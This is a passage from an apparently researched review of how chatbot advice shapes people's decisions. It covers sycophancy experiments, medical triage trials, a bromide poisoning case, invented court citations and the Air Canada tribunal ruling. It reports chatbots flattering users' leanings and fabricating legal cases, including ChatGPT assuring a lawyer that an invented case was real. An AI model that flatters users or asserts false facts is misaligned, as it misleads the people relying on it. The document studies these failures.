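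However, both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better or worse off without one. The researchers also blocked potentially harmful replies, although fewer than 1% of participants would have received any. Participants reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and someone whom GPT-4o told to take more walks might have gone walking anyway.

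*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted an AI's moral advice much less often when the AI gave bad reasons for it. This selectivity offers some protection, but not against bad advice that comes with fluent reasons.

A trial by Soh and colleagues, described in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), is closer to the nurse's situation. Participants spent four days reflecting on their career goals, either by talking with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in an online journal. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their plans. We can't tell from commitment alone whether this was a harm, because the agent talked people out of careers that suited them, or a gain, because they had been too sure.

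### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

To find out whether a chatbot makes choices worse, researchers need people who decide without one, and preferably decisions for which some answers are better than others. Conlon and Schwardmann had both in a March 2026 study of about 1,500 Americans. Each participant faced ten decisions from a set of 30 that other economists had assembled, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing savings between a safe account and a share fund, or deciding how much money to give a stranger.

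For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. They then made their final choice either right away or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. Some chats were with an ordinary version of GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In others, the model had hidden instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet people leaning in opposite directions ended up closer together, when they should have ended up further apart if they took the chatbot's responses at face value. The changes below are in standard deviations, relative to people who had no chat.

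| | Ordinary chatbot | More flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change among people leaning towards a higher number | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change among people leaning towards a lower number | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the gap between them | −0.22 | −0.03 |

Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, and the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of it. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, the more flattering version left the gap about the same, which shows that flattery influences people even though it didn't widen the gap.

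These results would have surprised most experts. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% also predicted that it would widen the gap.

A smaller gap between people's decisions isn't necessarily an improvement. Two people estimating the same tax bill should agree, and one who disagrees with everybody is probably wrong. But two people deciding how much to give a stranger may differ because one is more generous. If a chatbot brings their decisions closer together, it has made at least one of them act less like herself. Cheng, Lam and colleagues worry about this happening on a larger scale, since a few companies' models now answer personal questions from a great many people.

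The better evidence that choices improved comes from the tasks with a right answer, where a three-minute chat with the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by a modest 0.12 standard deviations. In the other tasks, people became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. They may have been right, but earlier experiments give many reasons not to rely on people's confidence after they talk to a chatbot.

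The results are unlikely to come from using an unusually frank model. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. Every one gave more supporting than opposing arguments, and about three quarters were less one-sided than the chatbot in the experiment. The researchers found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. Participants found the more flattering version slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, so existing chatbots may already flatter people about as much as people want.

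### Discounting the flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann propose a way that a one-sided adviser could bring people together. In their account, the chatbot has useful information about the best choice but slants it towards what the user wants to hear. Users who know how much it slants its advice can correct for that and still use the information.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a user starts at x, on the high side of a scale. The chatbot's honest estimate is s, but it adds k to please her. She expects it to add e, so she subtracts e from what it tells her, and gives the result a weight of w against her own view:

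final choice = (1 − w)x + w(s + k − e)

For a user on the low side, the signs of k and e are reversed. If users expect exactly as much flattery as they get, k and e cancel, and the chatbot draws everyone towards s no matter how much it flatters them.

Suppose two people have £100 each. One leans towards giving away £20 and the other £80, so the gap between them starts at £60. The chatbot's honest estimate is £50, and both give its advice a weight of 20%.

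| Slant towards each user | Chatbot recommends | Gap if they correct for the slant | Gap if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £50 and £50 | £48 | £48 |
| £15 | £35 and £65 | £48 | £54 |
| £40 | £10 and £90 | £48 | £64 |

The smaller gap in the experiment doesn't by itself show that people recognized the chatbot's flattery. In the middle row, even people who take the flattery at face value end up closer together, because the chatbot recommends something less extreme than they had in mind. They move apart only when it flatters them by recommending something more extreme.

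The best evidence that they did is that participants who used AI at least once a week moved closer together than those who used it less. Experience may have taught them how much praise to ignore. But the comparison was not randomised, so frequent users may differ in other ways. That explanation also fits poorly with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that habitual users were worse at distinguishing accurate medical instructions from altered ones. Perhaps people learn to recognise flattery from seeing so much of it, but not wrong facts, because nobody points them out.

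### More trust, similar donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, added human advisers to the comparison. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without discussing it. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

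| | GPT-5.5 | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Advisers who affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average amount suggested, if any | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 | – |

People rated the AI as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers. They also noticed that it was more sycophantic. Yet the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance.

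The experiment doesn't rule out an effect. The published test implies that, compared with no advice, the AI's advice could have lowered the average donation by as much as about £10, a third of the donation, or raised it by as much as about £1. The comparison with human advice is also less clear than it looks, because only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they were talking to one.

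The model's behaviour may help explain why so little changed. When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, it suggested about the same amount as the human advisers, because it accommodated the person it was talking to. Advice close to what people already had in mind won't change their decisions much, however much they trust the adviser. This leaves sensible plans intact but doesn't improve poor ones.

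These donations seem to conflict with Luettgau and colleagues' finding that three quarters of people said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. But most people can decide how much of a prize to give away without new information, while someone with a bad back may not have thought of the exercise a chatbot suggests. It is also easier to say you followed advice than to give up £97.

### What the chatbot replaces

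Whether a chatbot looks harmful can depend on what it is compared with. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what people would have done without it. The *Science* experiments on personal conflicts compared a flattering chatbot with a condemning one, but few people who quarrel with a sister have to choose between those two. Many would talk to a husband or a friend, who may be at least as quick to take their side.

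Maier and colleagues make a related objection, that the *Science* study measured sycophancy using human verdicts that came largely from Reddit, where people like to argue. In their own comparison, human advisers in a live chat still affirmed people much less often than the AI did, which partly answers the objection. But those advisers were also strangers, who have less reason than friends to be kind.

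Tappin's argument amounts to a weighted average. If a share sⱼ of users would otherwise have done j, then

average effect = Σⱼ sⱼ × (result with the chatbot − result with alternative j)

Suppose the quality of the nurse's decision would score 6 out of 10 if she used the chatbot, 7 if she talked to her friend in recruitment, and 4 if she brooded alone. If 30% of people like her would otherwise have asked a friend and the rest would have brooded, the chatbot raises the average score by 1.1. If 80% would otherwise have asked a friend, the same chatbot lowers the average by 0.4.

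The measured benefit of talking to a chatbot also depends on what it is compared with. In a loneliness experiment that Tappin describes, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, while the other two activities didn't reduce it. The study had no group that spent the time with friends or family. In other research, people who used ChatGPT to look up crime rates or vaccine safety had more accurate beliefs than people who looked up nothing, but did no better than people who searched the web.

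*When AI Gives Advice* reports that experts ranked personal advice from language models above the top-voted advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. But the experts judged only the text and couldn't see what happened to anyone who followed it.

We can use this argument to judge whether people are better off having a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot is as good as it should be. A company choosing between a more flattering and a less flattering version needs a comparison much like the one the *Science* team made. Tappin accepts that no single comparison is right for every purpose.

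It is also hard to find out what chatbots replace. Browsing records miss conversations over dinner, and people don't remember their habits accurately. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time diaries and experiments in which people stop using the product for a while. Even with these methods, what chatbots replace is hard to measure because it keeps changing. For example, the friend someone would have phoned may now be using a chatbot too.

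Lawyers will face the same problem with the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits manipulative systems that cause significant harm by leading people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". According to Tappin, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" means. It could mean using no chatbot, using a different version of the same one, or talking to neighbours.

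### Whether the findings conflict

Sharma and colleagues found people who sent messages they regretted, and Conlon and Schwardmann found people who made slightly better choices. Both findings can be right, partly because the chatbots had very different amounts of useful information to offer. A model's advice about tax tables and share funds includes a good deal that most people don't know, so it is still useful once the flattery is removed. Apart from the flattery, a reply to the nurse about her manager's motives contains only what she typed herself.

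This would explain why Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that an agreeable chatbot made people surer of themselves in personal conflicts, while choices in economic tasks moved the other way. The experiments also used different comparisons and outcomes, which could explain the contrast too. Conlon and Schwardmann allow that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake. They found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks involved matters such as sharing money with strangers and didn't require participants to admit they had treated a relative badly.

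Rare harms would also barely show in an experiment of this size. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had about 5,000 conversations with the ordinary chatbot. At the rate Sharma and colleagues report, about four of those would have involved severe distortion of beliefs, too few to affect the average. The true number was probably even lower, because such distortion is unlikely to develop in a three-minute conversation about a task like estimating a tax bill. Chatbots could help most users and still harm a few, and neither study was designed to weigh that benefit against that harm.

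A decision can turn out well without being the person's own, and this difference is the hardest to settle. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to protect a forest from developers but is short of time, and asks an AI to write a comment for the public consultation. The person understands the facts and knows what they value, but the comment doesn't reflect their position, so the action isn't their own. A score for accuracy or well-being could miss this. If the nurse resigns because a chatbot told her to and then finds a better job, her choice will look good in a follow-up survey, even if she could never have explained why she made it.

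Handing over a decision isn't always a loss, as Sharma and colleagues also say. People defer to doctors, and many would happily let a chatbot choose dinner. A verdict can even help someone discover her own view. Cheng, Lam and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin flip reflected what they already wanted. If the chatbot tells the nurse to resign and she notices that she feels dismayed, she has learned something about what she wants that a balanced list of options might not have taught her.

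Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how certain they were of their choices, but not why they had made them. A follow-up study could also ask for their reasons, then show them that one of the chatbot's arguments was false. Participants who had thought the decision through themselves should be able to say whether it still makes sense without that argument, while those who had only adopted its conclusion would probably have to ask the chatbot again.

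## Health, law, voting and customer service: trials and recorded cases

In most of the experiments so far, people who followed a wrong answer lost a few pence or nothing. When a chatbot's answer leads to a hospital stay or a court case, there is usually a record of what happened, but it often omits what the chatbot said.

### The man who replaced his salt

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. A standard blood test appeared to show far too much chloride, but the doctors worked out that bromide was causing a false reading. Bromide was once a common ingredient in sedatives, and too much can cause paranoia and hallucinations. The man's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

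*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a man who, after consulting ChatGPT, bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt for three months. He had read that table salt, which is sodium chloride, was bad for him, and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well, without medication, two weeks after he left.

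The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, but judging by the dates, they think he used version 3.5 or 4.0. He told them he had read that chloride could be swapped for bromide, and they suspect the answer was about something like cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

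So the answer may have been true, since bromide can replace chloride for some purposes. But no one asked the man what he planned to do with the bromide. Jaidka and Cai describe him as acting on a chatbot's "dietary suggestion", though his doctors could not establish that the chatbot had made one.

*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* (Live Science, 2025) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, when asked about the case, pointed to the company's terms. They say that its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions and that users shouldn't rely on the output as a sole source. Reading the terms wouldn't have warned the man that bromide is toxic, though they may matter in a lawsuit.

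The diagnosis is well supported, because his symptoms fitted bromide poisoning and improved with treatment. The link between the chat and the bromide depends on his recollection. But each step is plausible and the doctors got a similar answer themselves, which is enough to show that a person can come to harm this way.

One case can't show how often such harm happens. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of about 230 million people who discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. If one in a million of them came to serious harm each week, that would be about 12,000 people a year. Medical journals might describe only a handful of those cases, and the journals could look much the same if hardly anyone else had been harmed.

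Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, note that it is now common to hear from patients who correctly diagnosed themselves with a chatbot's help. These stories show that a chatbot can help with diagnosis. But people whose chatbot guessed wrongly have less reason to tell anyone, so the number of such stories is poor evidence of how likely a patient is to get the right diagnosis.

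### A good model in untrained hands

To measure those chances, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults made-up medical problems and asked them to imagine they were at home with the symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from looking after yourself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice.

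The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. A control group could use whatever they normally would, and most used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Separately, the researchers gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
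| Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right course of action when given the whole scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

After talking to a chatbot, participants named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. The control group did so in 47%, according to The Decoder. Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action at most 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

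The models' success rate fell by about a quarter because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message lacked important details, and only seven of those 16 participants added more later. Command R+ missed a case of gallstones after a participant didn't say where the pain was. Doctors are used to this and ask questions, because patients don't know which symptoms matter.

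The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Participants also left some of the chatbot's correct suggestions out of their answers. The chatbot suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 39% were right, so they seem to have dropped right suggestions almost as readily as wrong ones. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another was more careful and held back a symptom to see whether it fitted the chatbot's suggestion.

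The scoring exaggerates this second loss because it did not penalize wrong conditions. Someone who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have named a relevant one about twice as often as participants did. The gap was much smaller for the course of action, which matters more to a patient. The models' own choices were right 56% of the time on average, compared with about 43% for the participants.

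The chatbots didn't improve people's choices compared with a web search, though the study found no evidence that they made them worse. The chatbots' scores on medical licensing exam questions didn't predict how well participants would do, and neither did their results in conversations where a second model played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did.

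### Newer models and real patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat with late-2026 models, though some newer studies test parts of the problem.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tried to get complete accounts of people's symptoms by having a chatbot interview them. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead, as most chatbots do. The other four asked more questions before listing possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average. Clinicians read the same conversations and wrote their own lists, which were less likely than the chatbot's to include the diagnosis the person had received from a healthcare provider.

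The clinicians couldn't ask questions or examine anyone, so their job was harder than in a normal appointment. Breda and colleagues also scored the chatbot's five best guesses but didn't test how users interpreted them. In the earlier experiment, people had trouble choosing between two or three suggestions. Interviewing users better should help a chatbot find the right answer, but users still have to recognise it among the suggestions.

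Results also depend on how researchers ask the questions. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) reports tests of five newer models and attributes the failures to the format, which forced the model to pick from four options and prevented it from asking anything. The objection is fair, because patients don't ask for multiple-choice answers. But this study also tested models without patients, so it can't show that people would get to hospital in time.

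Chen and colleagues followed real patients, which the surveys about challenging professionals didn't do. Their month-long trial covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They randomly offered some patients a chatbot to use before seeing the doctor, and 17% of those patients used it.

The chatbot attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of those of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without reservation 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to AI companies' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to get into trouble over a harmful drug than an unnecessary scan.

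Patients who had been offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a starting point of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from 23%. Because so few used it, the effect on actual users must have been larger:

effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ share who used it = 4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points

This assumes the offer made no difference to patients who ignored it. The changes occurred mainly with doctors who said they were open to patients' views.

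Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe both antibiotics and traditional medicines, so some of these patients probably avoided a drug they didn't need. The chatbot may have helped them catch their doctors' mistakes. But the trial can't show which prescriptions were unnecessary. The chatbot also warned about antibiotics nearly every time they came up, so the warning gave a patient little information about her own case. Patients were no more likely to return within two weeks, so there was no sign of short-term harm.

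The chatbot had mixed effects on patients' relationship with their doctor. Patients who had been offered it were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, although the survey samples were small and some estimates were imprecise. Doctors agreed that these patients were less compliant, but found them easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms. Whether patients benefit from being less compliant depends on how good the doctor's advice was.

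A chatbot can also help people prepare for a medical appointment without second-guessing the doctor. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 802 US adults use either a Google chatbot designed to help people plan their questions or a plain chatbot built on the same model. They concluded that chatbots can safely help patients prepare, and that the one designed for the task helps more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it doesn't show how much better off they were than people who wrote a list of questions on their own. The researchers also didn't measure what happened at the appointments.

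### Court cases that never happened

Invented citations in court are the best-documented harm from ungrounded answers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer asked ChatGPT for precedents and put several invented ones in a brief. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them. According to the judge's opinion, the passenger's lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it was. He and a colleague later gave the court texts of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

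In 2023 the judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have since treated fabricated citations as a professional's failure to check, and haven't accepted software error as an excuse.

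The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases. The totals below come from the database's page (*AI Hallucination Cases*), eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the legal technology company Vaquill.

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| May 2026 | 1,455 |
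| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The total grew by almost three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day from then until October 2026. The United States accounts for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases. Most of the cases worldwide involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks.

The growth could mean that more people file invented citations, or that more courts notice them. eDiscovery Today doubts the second explanation, because better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is only partly convincing, because judges and opposing lawyers check the citations in front of them, and few people go back to a closed case to look for fakes.

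The database can't provide an error rate either, because it counts cases in which a court dealt with the problem but not people who used AI and cited real cases correctly. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Hicks points out that AI can produce an argument that quietly hurts the client, which is much harder to detect than a made-up case. The true number of damaging errors is therefore higher than 2,184, but the risk for any one filing could still be small.

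Legal training doesn't always prevent these errors. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. She reportedly got it from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, so she may not have chosen to consult a chatbot. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

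Legal research tools that look up documents before answering also make mistakes. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and others, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that such tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They can find a real case and still misstate what the court decided.

The Guardian also noted that people without lawyers often make these errors in employment tribunals. If the nurse took her complaint about the promotion to a tribunal, she would probably have no lawyer either. She might be unable to afford one and have no easy way to look up cases, and a chatbot could help her bring a claim she would otherwise have dropped. Chen and colleagues cite research by Shah and Levy showing that generative AI has substantially increased self-representation in US federal civil courts. Some of those people presumably had good claims. A database of invented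 citations shows what goes wrong for such people, but there is no similar database of claims that succeeded because a chatbot explained the procedure.

### Where and how to vote

A wrong answer about voting can be serious because people can't fix the resulting mistake once the polls have closed. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot where to vote, and it names the polling place from the previous election. She goes there after work, and by the time she finds the right one, it has closed.

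A chatbot's answer about voting could be grounded in a source and still cause a voter to miss the chance to vote, because election offices move polling places and change deadlines. A chatbot that repeats an outdated page may even link to an official website.

Other mistakes would be harmless, such as a registration deadline that is a week too early. To find out how often people lose their vote because of a chatbot's mistake, researchers would need to ask people what they had read and check whether they managed to vote.

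Jaidka and Cai describe an experiment in the United States and India that compared chatbots with a plain list of search results on political questions. The people with chatbots were more confident and reported learning more, but those whose chatbot used a search system based on GPT-4o became worse at recognising misinformation. They also judged its sources to be as credible as those of a conventional news aggregator, although the sources were less relevant and more controversial.

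### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. He asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. He bought the tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

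Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. As Blanchard and colleagues recount, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and so responsible for its own words. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy. The airline thought Moffatt should have read it, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. This is a more forgiving standard than courts apply to lawyers, and it seems right. A lawyer has a professional duty to check a citation, whereas a customer who asks a company about its own rules has already gone to the obvious source.

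The customer's conversation with the airline's chatbot took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot was probably an older kind that gave prepared answers, in which case a person may have written the mistake. The decision is therefore weak evidence about language models, although it is often cited as an example of AI hallucination. The source of the mistake doesn't change who was responsible, and to a customer a wrong answer written by a person looks the same as one generated by a model.

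The tribunal decided a small claim under Canadian law, and its decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The case concerned a company's statement about its own fares, so it doesn't settle whether an AI company is liable when a general chatbot gives someone bad advice about salt. Another practical difference from the salt case is that Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so the tribunal could read its exact wording.

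## What reduces the harm

The tribunal ruled for Jake Moffatt more than a year after he paid for his flights. Designers and researchers have tried to step in earlier by changing what chatbots write, how the screen displays it, or what people must do before acting on it.

Most of these remedies make people rely on chatbots less, which is easy to achieve but not always useful. A good remedy helps people reject wrong answers and still accept right ones.

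Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and adds "I'm not sure" to 30 of the 100. Its user ignores those 30 and accepts the other 70. If the chatbot hedges at random, about 49 of the answers she accepts are right, or 70%, the same share as with no hedges. If 20 of the hedges fall on wrong answers and 10 on right ones, she still accepts 70 answers, but 60 of them are right, or 86%.

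### Hedges in the right places

Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested hedges on medical questions in 2024. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance and made people's judgments more accurate, according to Do and Geyer's summary of the study in *Hide or Highlight* (2025). Jaidka and Cai report that these hedges worked better than generic third-person disclaimers. But *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that participants with AI were still less accurate overall than participants without it, even when they could search the web.

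People respond to fairly fine differences in wording. When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of Marvin's answers, nobody relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 52% relied on "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% on "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". Each person accounts for 4 percentage points, so the exact order means little, but readers can evidently pick up degrees of confidence from a phrase, not just whether to trust the answer.

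Making models choose the right phrase is harder. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations. It also describes a training method by Eikema and colleagues that brought models' hedges closer to their actual uncertainty.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) proposes correcting the wording after a model has answered. The method uses a list of hedging phrases, each with a curve that shows how confident it sounds. It picks phrases that fit the desired confidence, then asks a model to rewrite the answer in that tone without changing its meaning. A group of language models supplied the curves, so they may not match how confident the phrases sound to people. Readers of Japanese and English differ in how much they rely on a hedged answer, and curves made by models can't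 establish how either group interprets a phrase like "pretty sure".

The best evidence that better-placed hedges would help is still the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues. Matching the tone of answers to the model's probabilities helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Highlighting errors or removing them

A chatbot could also mark the doubtful parts of an answer, or leave them out. Do and Geyer compared these approaches in a study of 148 IBM employees. Each read four AI-written biographies of obscure people and judged whether one statement about each person was correct. Participants could follow a link to the person's Wikipedia page, which the researchers told them to treat as accurate. On average, 43% of the facts in the original biographies were wrong.

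| Version of the biography | Trust (1 to 5) | Correct judgments | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the AI wrote it | 3.2 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong parts highlighted | 3.2 | 66% | 37% |
| Right parts highlighted | 3.3 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong parts removed | 3.9 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong parts made vague | 3.9 | 90% | 56% |

In the vague version, "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s". People were significantly better at judging statements when the errors were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted, though neither version was significantly better than the untouched biography. Those who saw highlighted errors also opened Wikipedia least often. That difference could be due to chance, but some of them may have assumed the highlighting meant that somebody had already checked the text.

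Human annotators had labelled every fact in the experiment, so it shows what removal can do when the errors are already identified. Real software has to estimate which facts are wrong, and if its estimates are mediocre, it may have to delete many true statements. Removal also raised people's trust in a model that had got nearly half its facts wrong, which would leave them badly prepared for its next answer if nobody had removed the errors from it.

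### Sources that people can open

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources separately. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable links, some with both and some with neither. The links were real and relevant, and mostly led to accurate information.

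The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. The final one assumes that the rates at which people accept right and wrong answers would each stay the same if the AI were right more often.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct when AI is right 50% of the time | Correct if AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
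| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

When people saw answers without sources or explanations, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, while adding explanations raised acceptance of both.

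The best display depends on how often the AI is right. Showing sources alone worked best when half of the answers were wrong, but with a mostly reliable chatbot, people would lose more by rejecting right answers. Chatbot answers normally include an explanation, and adding sources to it made people slightly better at both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

Participants opened a source in only 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time and gave the AI's wrong answer the other 63%. People who had links but did not open them were correct 24% of the time, and people who had no links about 20%. Participants chose whether to click, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference.

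Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier. The researchers suggest that designers could highlight contradictions, which seems worth testing because a reader can notice one without knowing the subject.

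These results depend on good links. Irrelevant links, like the random citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, may make an answer seem more credible without protecting anyone.

### Doubting the chatbot and using it anyway

More detailed sourcing doesn't necessarily change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one to evidence in scientific papers. It flags both claims that the papers don't support and points in the papers that the answer leaves out. In a test, 26 NASA researchers and engineers edited AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, once with the interface and once with ordinary source citations.

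Average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary citations. But participants edited the drafts about equally in both conditions. The team measured reliance as

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

after discarding minor words such as "the". An untouched draft scores 1. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

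This measure doesn't show whether people kept errors. A researcher who checked every claim, found them all correct and left the draft alone would score as completely reliant, while someone who rewrote the true sentences and kept the false ones would score as independent. PaperTrail made people more doubtful, but they needed time to act on their doubts. Participants had only about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

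Yazan and colleagues made chatbot answers easier to check. Their 199 participants answered six questions on a page with a chatbot and a web search button below it, and could also use any other site. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Most people either visited ordinary websites on all six questions (82 people) or never did (63). The question made almost no difference to who checked, but people who trusted chatbots more checked less.

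The table shows how the odds of a correct answer changed with each standard deviation of a trait or behaviour. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled.

| | When the chatbot was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Self-rated knowledge of AI | 0.9* | 1.5 |
| Visits to other AI tools | 1.7 | 1.1* |
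| Visits to ordinary websites | 0.9* | 1.1* |

\* Could easily be chance.

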